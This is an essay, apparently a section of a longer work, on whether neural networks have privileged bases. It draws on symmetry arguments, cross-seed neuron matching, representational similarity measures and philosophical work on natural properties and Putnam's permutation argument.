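Unlike ordinary angles, the angles given by this formula stay the same when we replace every $g$ by $A^{-\top}g$. The inverse covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}A^\top$, and all the factors of $A$ cancel in the inner product. Provided the diversity condition holds, every model with the same next-token probabilities therefore gives the same angle between the same two differences, however it stores its vectors.

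It is less clear whether they are also facts about concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch's requirement leaves a free scale for each of a full set of separable concepts, and they have no principle for choosing the scales, so their formula is one of many that would satisfy the requirement. Weighting every token equally in the covariance is another choice, and weighting tokens by frequency would produce different angles. Yao and colleagues report an objection by Satvik Golechha and others that nearly perpendicular directions are expected in a high-dimensional space anyway, and that dividing by the covariance can itself produce them.

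For any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them all perpendicular, because we can map them to the axes of a new coordinate system and use ordinary angles there. Saying that some inner product makes gender perpendicular to language therefore tells us almost nothing, a problem similar to one Newman raised. The claim that the inverse covariance makes them perpendicular could be false, but it is good evidence about concepts only if concepts we can vary independently come out clearly closer to perpendicular than concepts we can't.

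In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described the "J-space", a subspace of a model's internal states identified by its relation to what the model can output. A subspace defined by its effect on outputs can, like Guda's leading directions, move with the states when we change coordinates, so it doesn't need special axes to be well defined. But we would still be free to choose directions within it.

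### Removing the symmetries

Instead of looking for what survives the symmetries, we could build networks that have fewer of them. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this in two ways. One design fixes some of the weights into each neuron at random values before training, with a different pattern of fixed weights for every neuron, so the neurons can no longer trade places. The other replaces the elementwise nonlinearity by

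$$\sigma(x) = \eta(Fx) \odot x,$$

where $F$ is a fixed random matrix, $\eta$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each output now depends on a random mixture of all the inputs. They prove that this function almost surely allows neither permutations nor rescalings of the neurons. They also prove that, in a two-layer network with square invertible weight matrices and a nonlinearity that allows no linear symmetries at all, the function determines every single weight.

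They then trained pairs of networks from different starting points and tested the average of each pair's weights. For ordinary networks, this average usually performs badly. Networks with fixed weights gave the best results on digits, small photographs and a graph of scientific papers, better than ordinary networks whose neurons the researchers had matched before averaging. Networks with the new nonlinearity did better than unmatched ordinary networks but worse than matched ones.

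Both members of a pair shared the same fixed random values, which may explain part of the agreement. In one example, the fixed weights had a typical size of 1 and the trained ones about 0.03, so the fixed weights could largely determine each neuron's role before training began. A random matrix is enough to leave a network with only one possible set of coordinates, but that is no reason to expect those coordinates to correspond to anything in the data.

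### Which symmetries count

A well-known difficulty with the philosophers' principle is that the usual formal definitions of a symmetry include maps between situations that clearly differ, as Gordon Belot argued in "Symmetry and Equivalence" (2013). For example, the equations for a planet orbiting a star have a symmetry that turns a circular orbit into an elongated one with the same energy, but nobody concludes that the shape of an orbit is surplus. Restricting the principle to symmetries that preserve everything real would require us to know what is real before we could use it.

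Suppose one setting of a network's weights adds two numbers by carrying digits, and another setting of the same architecture gives identical answers from a memorised table. The map that swaps these two settings and leaves all others alone preserves every network's function. If maps like this count as symmetries, the difference between carrying and looking up is surplus, and so is every other fact about how a network computes. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) enlarges the set of symmetries differently, by including input-dependent maps that would make even a sigmoid layer's neuron axes arbitrary.

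Yao and colleagues exclude the swap by requiring a symmetry to act on activations through one fixed map, whatever the weights and the input. This restriction is sensible because changing coordinates inside a head affects nothing outside it, so it looks like a change of description, while the swap replaces one procedure with another. But they also argue that a quantity belongs to the parameters and not to the model if it differs between two parameter settings that compute the same function. That criterion is too strict for someone who wants to know which procedure a network uses, because two procedures can compute the same function.

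They consider the objection that training produces one particular network, whose geometry is a fact about it. They accept this, but reply that anyone who makes a more general claim has to show that the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs. Training may in fact restrict the geometry more than the architecture does. Zhao, Walters and colleagues derive quantities that stay constant during gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a head without RoPE, one of them is

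$$W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top.$$

If the weights start out very small, this difference stays close to zero, and for typical weights only rotations of the coordinates keep it there. The rewritten head in the table, with its stretched queries and shrunken keys, would be hard to reach from such a start. Angles between keys could then reflect something systematic about training, although Adam doesn't obey this conservation law.

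### Fixed but undivided

Symmetry-invariant structure is largely independent of our choices. RoPE's planes can't mix, and softmax depends only on differences between scores, whether or not anyone stipulates it. We partly choose which symmetries to count, but that choice is easy to defend for linear changes inside a head.

How much a claim rules out depends on how much it covers. Specifying a head's query-key product rules out nearly every other account of what the head attends to. Specifying structure only up to a linear map rules out much less, and may rule out nothing on a sample with no more inputs than the layer has dimensions. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and others that, on such a sample, similarity measures unaffected by linear maps can't tell two networks apart if the activation vectors are linearly independent. The claim about "easy" and "lucky" is informative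 because it means that four vectors are linearly dependent.

By definition, these structures stay the same when we rewrite a network. Retraining is a harder test of their stability, because the theorem about final states covers only models that assign the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues show by construction that models can differ little by the usual measure but greatly in geometry.

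The query-key product is more clearly relevant to a head's computation than the outlier axes are, since every score the head computes depends on it. The product determines which 128 dimensions the head reads, and RoPE splits the head's computation among 64 planes, but neither identifies the features within those dimensions. Finding them still requires something that breaks the remaining symmetry, such as sparsity.

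## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same directions

Even if something breaks the remaining symmetry and sets some directions apart, the same cause might set different directions apart when the network is retrained from another random seed. A direction can matter in one network and still be an accident of its starting weights, which is why the stability requirement is stricter for claims about networks in general. Testing those claims requires retraining the network itself, not just a sparse autoencoder that describes it.

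### What each measure leaves out

Take the two small linear networks that both compute $4x_1 + 3x_2$. For the same two inputs, one has the hidden states $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$, and the rotated one has $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$. In both networks each state has length 5 and the two states are at right angles, so the inner products are the same. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of similarity, compares nothing else. If $K_{ij}$ is the inner product between the states that inputs $i$ and $j$ produce in one network, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the other network, then

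$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}},$$

after subtracting each network's average state. The two networks get a perfect score of 1.

If we match neurons instead, the rotation shows. Over the two inputs, the original neurons respond with $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$, and the rotated ones with $(3,-4)$ and $(4,3)$. The best one-to-one matching gives each pair a cosine similarity of only 0.6. (The other matching gives 0.8 and $-0.8$.)

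| Measure | Changes that don't affect it |
|---|---|
| linear regression, canonical correlation | invertible linear maps |
| CKA, representational similarity analysis, Procrustes distance | rotations and uniform scaling |
| overlap of nearest neighbours | anything that keeps each input's nearest neighbours |
| correlation of matched neurons | reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor |

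High scores on the measures in the first three rows can't support a claim about a basis, because every rotated copy of the network would score just as well.

Matching neurons can also mislead, because a wide enough layer will resemble almost anything if each neuron is paired with its best match. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives the example of two three-neuron networks with nothing in common, and a six-neuron network that contains copies of all their neurons. Both small networks match the large one perfectly, although they don't match each other at all. The paper's soft matching method counts every neuron in each network equally, and it gives the large network a score of one half with each small one.

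### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's states. Researchers take the early layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, freeze both, and train only a connecting layer. Godfrey and colleagues did this with 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, trained from different random seeds to about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the connecting layer could be any linear map plus a constant, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder the channels and rescale them by positive factors, which are the symmetries of ReLU, the stitched networks lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested.

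That is a good result for such a restricted map, which has only one adjustable number per channel apart from the order of the channels. Low-rank linear maps have more adjustable numbers and did significantly worse, but they are a weak baseline because they discard most of the layer's information.

If two networks differed only by ReLU's symmetries, reordering and rescaling their neurons would not reduce accuracy. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that one network's neurons are not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's. Godfrey and colleagues also measured the similarity of the layers directly, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With only permutations and scaling allowed, the similarity was 0.62 in an early layer and 0.44 in a deeper one. Allowing any rotation raised these to 0.77 and 0.51, so a different choice of axes would explain only part of the mismatch.

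The success of general linear maps is easier to over-interpret. It shows that a linear map can give the later layers of one network the information they need from the other's states. But the connecting layer was trained on the classification task, so it only had to carry over information that helps distinguish ten categories.

### Matching neurons across seeds

In infinitely wide layers, the randomness of the starting weights would average out, and two networks would have the same neurons, though possibly in a different order. Brown and colleagues found that widening their networks barely improved the match, so they saw no sign of approaching this limit.

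The weight-averaging test apparently overstates how similar two networks' neurons are, because wide networks tolerate noise well. In earlier work, researchers matched the neurons of two networks, averaged their weights, and found that the averaged network performed better the wider the networks were. This seemed to show that wide networks learn similar neurons. Brown and colleagues found that performance also improves with width without any matching. Even averaging a trained network with a random one harms performance less when the networks are wider.

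They also compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones. At all but the narrowest widths, the untrained pairs had the higher correlation, so a high correlation is not enough to show that two networks have learned the same features. Perhaps untrained neurons mostly respond to the same coarse properties of an image, such as brightness, while trained neurons specialise in different ways.

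The correlation rose considerably when the networks shared their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second from a new random start. Sharing two blocks was enough to produce the rise in both ConvNeXt models and vision transformers. These designs have a residual stream. The early layers may write to it in a basis reached by chance, and the later layers may then align with that basis.

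### Evidence for shared axes

Khosla and Williams tested whether neurons in two networks match better than arbitrary directions would. They took two trained image classifiers and gradually rotated the activations of one. The correlation of matched neurons fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened with networks that differed in their seed, in their architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or in their training images. If the networks shared a space but not its axes, rotation should have made no systematic difference.

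This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding because the two studies use different baselines. Neurons in trained networks can match each other better than rotated axes do, but still worse than neurons in untrained networks do. Neither study suggests a close match.

Brains may share some of these axes. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and learning objectives, and between networks and the brain systems that process the same kind of input. In their earlier paper, Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs, and the result depended on the measure. Linear regression ranked three visual pathways in much the same order for every model. With soft matching,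 however, the classifiers fitted the ventral pathway, which is associated with recognising objects, better than the other two, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers. The brain axes in this comparison were voxels, each of which pools the activity of many neurons, so it can't show that single cells match single units.

It is unclear whether networks gain anything by using these axes. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer's neurons either towards or away from those of a reference network. At every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. But the similarity score they used also depends on what the whole population of neurons represents, so pushing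 a network towards a trained reference guides it towards a good solution, and pushing it away penalises good solutions. To isolate the effect of the axes, one would want to compare these networks with others pushed towards a rotated copy of the same reference.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect shared axes. It argues that when networks are minimal solutions to a hard task, performing the same is enough to guarantee that they match down to single units. Most trained networks are far from minimal, so the poor matches in wide networks don't contradict this. Only the narrowest trained networks matched better than random ones, which may slightly support the argument, although CIFAR-10 isn't really a hard task any more.

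### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted the neurons that recur within sets of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the neuron's best correlation with any axis of a randomly rotated copy of the other model's layers. This step avoids the problem described above, which would otherwise arise because each match is the best of tens of thousands of candidates. A neuron counts as universal if its correlation exceeds the rotated baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

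By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 are universal. The share was about the same in a Pythia model and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis, and the choice greatly affects how many neurons pass. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar test to the small model at three points in training. At the last of these, 11.3% of neurons passed with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

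A universal neuron's best correlation was on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar of the other models than in the least similar, so these neurons don't seem to pass because of a chance match with one model. Many of these neurons also have a clear interpretation. One is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical texts.

Before the nonlinearity, a universal neuron's value is usually negative and occasionally very positive. The values of other neurons typically look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3. This fits the earlier example of two features in a plane, where the cloud of states revealed the axes if the features were sparse but not if they were Gaussian. The neurons that recur may each carry a single sparse feature, while the others carry mixtures that can differ from one run to the next. This conjecture would explain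 why some neurons in a layer recur almost exactly and many don't.

Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next point they examined. They also report that zeroing the outputs of all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing those of all other neurons changed them very little. I would not put much weight on this second result yet, because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total and it is hard to believe that they contribute so little to the model's predictions.

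### Agreement up to rotation

The best-known claim about convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". For example, a language model that reads captions and a vision model given the matching photographs tend to agree on which items are similar, and more capable models agree more. This agreement is about similarity between items and doesn't concern individual neurons.

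*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the hypothesis is unclear about what the networks are converging to, since a probability distribution over events in the world isn't itself a representation. Huh and colleagues do describe an ideal representation, in which the inner product of the vectors for two events $a$ and $b$ is

$$u_a^\top u_b = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

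If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the inner product of their vectors is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Rotating all the vectors preserves every inner product, so even two networks that both reached this ideal could have entirely different axes. Determining the directions would require a further assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that dictionary learning provides one by assuming that the shared causes behind the data are sparse.

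Part of the measured convergence is also an effect of size. Suppose the states of two networks are independent Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, so that the networks share nothing. For $n$ inputs, the diagonal entries of both tables of inner products are about $d$, because every state has a squared length of about $d$. The off-diagonal entries are random, with a typical size of $\sqrt d$. They cancel in the numerator of CKA but not in the denominator, which gives

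$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 dimensions score about 0.09, and two unrelated layers of 4,000 dimensions score 0.8. (Some versions of CKA correct for this.)

When Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, adjusted similarity measures for the similarity expected by chance, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. Networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, even between vision and language, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. This is a weak form of agreement, because points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 100. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the trend for better models to be more similar had originally appeared only in the nearest-neighbour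 measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between local and global results is hard to interpret, because the measures differ both in scale and in whether they compare neighbours or distances.

None of these measures determines what a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem, which philosophers usually introduce with a mental state that is caused by horses, and also by cows on dark nights. The state correlates with horses, but it correlates even better with the presence of either a horse or a cow in the dark. Correlation alone therefore can't establish that the state means "horse", and the same ambiguity would remain if two networks shared the state.

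### A model in which agreement is exact

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about an idealised case. The network is

$$f(x) = M^O\, W_D \cdots W_1\, M^I x,$$

where training changes only the $W$ matrices. The fixed invertible matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ stand for the rest of the network and can differ between two networks, and so can an invertible transformation of the inputs. As in any linear network, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and in most of them the hidden layers of the two networks don't agree.

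SGD may be more likely to reach some of these settings than others. With a small step size $\eta$, it approximately minimises the loss plus $\eta$ times the average squared length of the gradient. For a network with only two weights, $f(x) = w_2w_1x$, the squared length of the gradient is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The weights $(1,4)$ and $(2,2)$ give the same function, but the sums are 17 and 8, so the extra term is smaller for the balanced pair. With matrices, the same balancing fixes how the hidden layer is stretched but not how it is rotated, because rotation doesn't change the length of the gradient. By the theorem, at any global minimum of this combined objective, as $\eta$ goes to zero, all hidden layers of both networks have the same inner products up to an overall scale.

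The proof requires label noise to be independent of the inputs, and Ziyin and Chuang list six ways the agreement can fail. One is training with infinitely small steps, which removes the extra term and preserves differences from the starting weights. Another is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. In their example, it makes the hidden states depend on how each network's inputs were transformed, but the same formula implies that two equally deep networks with identical inputs would still agree up to rotation.

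The theorem is also too strong to describe real networks, because it implies that every hidden layer has the same representation as every other, up to a rotation. The intermediate layers in its model only rotate their input and do little computation. In GPT-2, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's closest match in another network tends to be at a similar depth, which suggests that layers do different work. Ziyin and Chuang report a CKA of around 0.2 between real models, while the theorem predicts 1, the maximum. Even in the theorem's ideal case, the axes are arbitrary.

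### What is shared, and what follows

The studies compare different things, so we can't rank neurons, linear structure and distances by how well networks agree on them. The experiments on neurons and stitching mostly compared networks of the same design trained from different seeds, while the work on distances compared models as different as a vision model and a language model. Across seeds, linear maps recover nearly everything a classifier's later layers need, reordering and rescaling neurons recovers much of it, and a few percent of GPT-2's neurons have close counterparts. Across very different models, the best evidence is for agreement about which items are neighbours.

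Agreement between separately trained networks tests whether a direction is stable enough to support a general claim, though it doesn't make the direction privileged. The test is only partly independent of the analyst. Whether two neurons respond alike is a fact about the networks, but the analyst chooses which transformations to ignore, and that choice can turn a similarity of 0.6 into a perfect match. The test rules out the most when it compares individual neurons. The claim that every GPT-2 has a neuron for commas could easily be false, and the same claim about most other neurons is false. The claim that two layers agree up to a linear map rules out much less.

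Whether a direction recurs across networks is an unreliable guide to how much it matters to the computation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that networks may represent simple features more strongly and more consistently than complex ones. Researchers who look only for what networks share would then find the simple features and miss complex ones that the computation also depends on. The experiments that rotated a trained layer suggest that a direction found in only one network can matter as much to that network as a shared one.

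## Can privileged structure do the work of natural properties?

Lewis wanted naturalness to exclude the interpretations that would make almost any theory true. Structure in a network could play the same part if it met the four requirements, but each of the five sources falls short somewhere:

| Source | Independence | Selectivity | Stability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elementwise nonlinearity | met | fixes the axes up to order and scale | the axes stay put in one network, but neurons respond differently across seeds | the computation uses the axes, but many features lie elsewhere |
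| Adam | met | fixes a few outlier axes | lost after a harmless rotation or with another optimizer | not met |
| sparsity | partly met, since the analyst sets the dictionary's size and penalty | high in the theorems, much lower in practice | about half the directions recur in nearly every retrained autoencoder | later layers use what the recurring directions carry |
| symmetry | met | high for a head's query-key product, low for claims up to a linear map | certain when we rewrite the weights, uncertain when we retrain | met for attention scores, but leaves features undivided |
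| agreement between networks | partly met, since the analyst chooses the measure | high for single neurons, low for shared neighbours | tests it directly | a poor guide |

Independence is the easiest criterion to meet, because a network has many objective peculiarities. Relevance is harder. Nonlinearities and symmetries provide information about the computation but don't identify features, while sparse dictionaries are designed to find features but depend most on the analyst's choices. Selectivity and stability also conflict, since claims about single neurons rule out a lot but mostly don't carry over to a retrained network.

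The sources can also favour different directions in the same space. In a residual stream, Adam favours a few stored axes, a sparse dictionary contains thousands of overlapping directions, and the architecture favours no direction. Lewis had one ranking of properties, with those of physics at the top, whereas a network has several partial rankings and no rule for combining them. Anyone comparing the two therefore has to specify which structure is meant to constrain which claim.

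### Is a privileged basis just more theory?

Putnam's "just more theory" reply depends on the view that a correct interpretation only has to make our sentences true, which Sider (2022) calls pure descriptivism in *Dasgupta's Detonation*. Someone could try the same reply with a network, by treating "ReLU acts on each neuron separately" as just one more sentence to be interpreted. A perverse interpretation can make this sentence true of a rotated basis by changing what "neuron" and "separately" mean.

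The obvious reply is that the nonlinearity acts on the coordinates however we describe them. When we rotated the small network and put ReLU in its hidden layer, one output rose from 5 to 6.6, and redefining "neuron" would not change it back.

A stronger objection, which doesn't reinterpret our words, is that whether a function acts "separately" depends on the choice of coordinates. ReLU acts separately on the neuron coordinates and mixes the rotated ones, but perhaps every function acts separately in some coordinates, in which case this would not be a distinction.

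We can answer this without presupposing the neuron basis. Let $F$ be a nonlinearity on whole activation vectors, and suppose it acts separately along some basis $b_1, \dots, b_n$, so that changing the amount of one basis vector in the input changes only the amount of that vector in the output. If $u$ lies along $b_1$ and $v$ along $b_2$, then

$$F(u+v) = F(u) + F(v) - F(0).$$

Now suppose $F$ applies a function $\sigma$ to each neuron, and that $b_1$ and $b_2$ both have a non-zero entry for the same neuron. By lengthening, shortening or reversing $u$ and $v$, we can give that neuron any two inputs $s$ and $t$, so

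$$\sigma(s+t) = \sigma(s) + \sigma(t) - \sigma(0) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

ReLU does not satisfy this equation for $s=1$ and $t=-1$, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Among continuous functions, only those with a straight-line graph satisfy it. So no two basis vectors can have nonzero components on the same neuron, and since there are as many vectors as neurons, each vector lies along one neuron's axis. The argument also covers GELU and the sigmoid, whose permutation symmetries alone did not single out the axes. For Bird's isotropic tanh, no basis of this kind exists.

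The critic's last option is to allow curved coordinates. If we can bend activation space freely enough, we can make a layer look like almost anything. But the next layer multiplies activations by weights and adds the results, and curved coordinates generally turn this addition into a different operation. The network's additions therefore support its linear structure in the same way as its nonlinearity supports the axes, and neither is just more theory open to reinterpretation.

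### Permuting neurons and permuting interpretations

A privileged basis still leaves the order of the neurons open, and Putnam's argument needed only a permutation. Take a network with three inputs, which measure how much a picture looks like a cat, a dog and a teapot. Each input goes to its own ReLU neuron, and the output is $3h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The table gives the output for a clear picture of each kind, first with the network intact and then with one neuron set to zero:

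| | cat | dog | teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| first neuron at zero | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| second neuron at zero | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| third neuron at zero | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose we move the first neuron to second place, the second to third and the third to first, and each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. This only renames the neurons, so the output is the same for every picture. The neuron that responds to cats is now second in the list, but setting it to zero still lowers the output for a cat from 3 to 0.

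Suppose we keep the network fixed but permute the interpretation, so that "the cat detector" refers to the third neuron, "the dog detector" to the first and "the teapot detector" to the second. The claim "setting the cat detector to zero lowers the output for a cat from 3 to 0" is now false, because setting the third neuron to zero leaves that output at 3. Of the six ways to assign the three labels, only one makes this claim and the matching claims about dogs and teapots all true.

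Only the neurons need interpreting, not the language we use to describe the experiment. We could make the permuted interpretation fit by taking "a cat" to mean a teapot and "3" to mean 1, but that would reinterpret our description as well.

In some networks, it may be possible to permute the neurons within each layer without changing any weight or bias, even with the inputs and outputs held fixed. Each neuron in the first layer then has the same incoming weights and bias as the neuron it replaces, so the two have the same activation for every input. The same is then true in the second layer, and so on through the network. These permutations therefore only exchange duplicate neurons, and can't swap a cat detector with a dog detector.

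Putnam's argument applies again if we ignore what the inputs and outputs are. If all three neurons have an outgoing weight of 1 and the inputs have no labels, all six assignments fit the wiring equally well. Someone who knew only this wiring would be in the same position as Newman's opponent.

Causal claims also help rule out interpretations that use mixtures of neurons. Suppose we interpret the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, as standing for cats. If a cat puts the layer in the state $(1,0,0)$, removing the component along this direction leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the experiment tests how the output responds to a state the layer cannot be in. Setting a neuron to zero never creates a negative activation, though it can create a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

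### Natural relative to what?

Lewis ranks properties by naturalness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes those at the top as perfectly natural. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák 2021) measures a property's distance from the top by the length of its definition in fundamental physical terms. For example, a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom needs only an electron, a proton and the relation of orbiting. If the intended interpretation of a language takes $n$ symbols to define, a permuted version needs additional symbols to state the permutation, so it is less natural however large $n$ is.

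Absolute naturalness seems to give the right result for neurons. A neuron's activation is physically a pattern of charge on a chip, and its definition is enormous. A rotated coordinate such as $0.6h_1 - 0.8h_2$ needs two such definitions and some arithmetic, so it is less natural. But the same reasoning applies to the residual stream. The chip stores each of the stream's coordinates in separate memory cells, so the stored axes count as more natural than rotated ones, even though the model computes the same function in either basis. Absolute naturalness therefore favors one basis over the others when, for claims about computation, they should rank equally.

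A better approach is to define directions in terms of the architecture's layers, matrices and nonlinearities, and to rank them by the length of their definitions. Neurons then rank ahead of their mixtures in a ReLU layer, and no axes rank first in the residual stream. But the length of a definition depends on the terms we start from. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are neuron activations, and let $r_1 = 0.6h_1 - 0.8h_2$ and $r_2 = 0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$. Then $h_1 = 0.6r_1 + 0.8r_2$, so someone who starts from the rotated coordinates needs longer definitions for the neurons. Goodman's "grue" and "green" have the same symmetry, since we can define either one using the other and a date.

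Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which interventions break such a tie. In a small circuit, one gate $B_1$ computes whether the first two inputs agree, another gate $B_2$ does the same for the last two, and the output is 1 exactly when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. We could also describe the circuit with the variables $D_1$, which equals $B_1$, and $D_2$, which is 1 exactly when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. Then $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so each vocabulary defines the other equally briefly. However, if we force the first gate to its other value, only $B_1$ changes in the first vocabulary, while both $D_1$ and $D_2$ change in the second. If the circuit has separate parts for $B_1$ and $B_2$, that is a reason to treat them as the basic variables.

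In "Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties" (2004), Jonathan Schaffer argues that every level of science supplies sparse, or natural, properties, not just fundamental physics, because the properties of chemistry and biology also account for similarities and causal powers. Neurons and attention scores might qualify on this view. But researchers risk arguing in a circle if they count a direction as natural because their theory uses it, and then defend the theory because its directions are natural.

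Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen relativised laws in a similar way. Lewis took the laws of nature to be the generalisations in the system that best balances simplicity and strength when stated in perfectly natural terms. Callender and Cohen let each science choose its own kinds and then find the best system in those terms. This explains how ecology can have laws before physics is complete, but gruesome kinds also have a best system. In a network, the architecture limits the choice of kinds. An analyst still decides whether to study neurons or whole heads, but the architecture determines which numbers the nonlinearity acts on. A privileged basis can therefore be relative to an architecture without being stipulated by the analyst.

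If we rank directions by a network's architecture, we can't always compare networks of different designs. J. Robert G. Williams objected to Lewis that some rival interpretations, such as one that assigns classes of whole numbers to predicates, are not permutations of the intended one, so we can't assume their definitions are longer. Drobňák replies that the comparison only makes sense if we define both interpretations in the same fundamental terms. By the same standard, we can use the architecture to rank a neuron above a mixture of neurons within one GPT-2 layer, but not to rank that neuron against a direction in a network with no elementwise nonlinearity. Claims that cover both designs need other evidence, such as similar responses to the same inputs.

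### Vehicles and contents

Knowing which states and directions a network's computation uses doesn't tell us what they represent. Philosophers call these states and directions vehicles, meaning the internal items that carry content. Suppose we put the small ReLU network, in which one neuron is on for $(1,2)$ and off for $(2,-1)$, into a weather station where the inputs measure temperature and pressure. We then put an identical copy into a camera where the inputs measure contrast at two points. The weights and the privileged axes are the same, but the neuron indicates different things in the two devices, so no fact about the basis can determine what it indicates.

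A structuralist can answer that content depends on relations among many states. For example, the state for blue would be the one closer to the state for purple than to the state for orange. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, examine this idea for brains and conscious experience. They argue that one structure can match another without representing it. In Putnam's example, an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, but Churchill had no effect on the trail, and it does not represent him. A structure of neural states is a serious candidate for determining content only if later processes can exploit it, meaning that its relations systematically affect what those processes do. Paßler and Doerig take this requirement from work on structural representation, including Nicholas Shea's.

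In networks, symmetries help us find relations that fail the test. The two equivalent attention heads had the same scores, although the angle between the keys was 90° in one head and 11° in the other. Later computation depends on the keys only through the scores, so it can exploit differences in score but not the angle itself. A relation must therefore be unchanged by every symmetry to be exploitable inside a head, though this isn't sufficient, since the network may never use the relation.

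Paßler and Doerig add that the surrounding computation helps determine what the dimensions of an activation space stand for, and that the space is highly ambiguous without this context. They think that patterns of activation can meet their criteria when we include it, but that anatomical and causal structures can't.

One might doubt that an activation space can be a vehicle. A layer is in one state at a time, so when it is in the state for blue, the states for purple and orange are nowhere in the network. If representations have to be parts of a mechanism, a space of merely possible states does not seem to qualify. I think the best answer is that the weights of the next layer are always present and determine how that layer would respond to each of the other states. The similarity between two states then consists in a standing disposition of the network. This answer gives up the idea that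 the network contains an actual map, so it may not satisfy someone who wanted one.

Structure might still exclude some contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* describe a proposal by Graham Oddie, inspired by Peter Gärdenfors, that a predicate stands for a property only if it corresponds to a convex region of a quality space, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members. This would count against reading a state as "horse, or cow in the dark" if the states for the two kinds of scene lay far apart, with states for other things between them. Invertible linear maps preserve convexity, so it is well defined even in a layer we know only up to such a map. The notes report that Lewis considered two factors that make a property less natural, namely how dissimilar its instances can be and how much other things are mixed in among them.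 The first depends on distances, which a linear map can change.

But convexity is too easy to satisfy in a transformer. Normalisation that divides each state by its length puts all the states on a sphere, and no point of a sphere lies between others. So for any finite class of inputs, however miscellaneous, we can draw a convex region that contains their states and no other observed state. A useful requirement would also have to let us predict which new inputs fall in the region.

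Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* traces this kind of emptiness to the usual meaning of "the world has structure $W$", which requires only that the relation exist as a set of ordered tuples. Kleiner's strategy is to replace this condition with one that isn't automatically satisfied. For networks, a good replacement is exploitability, which means the relation counts only if later layers respond to it.

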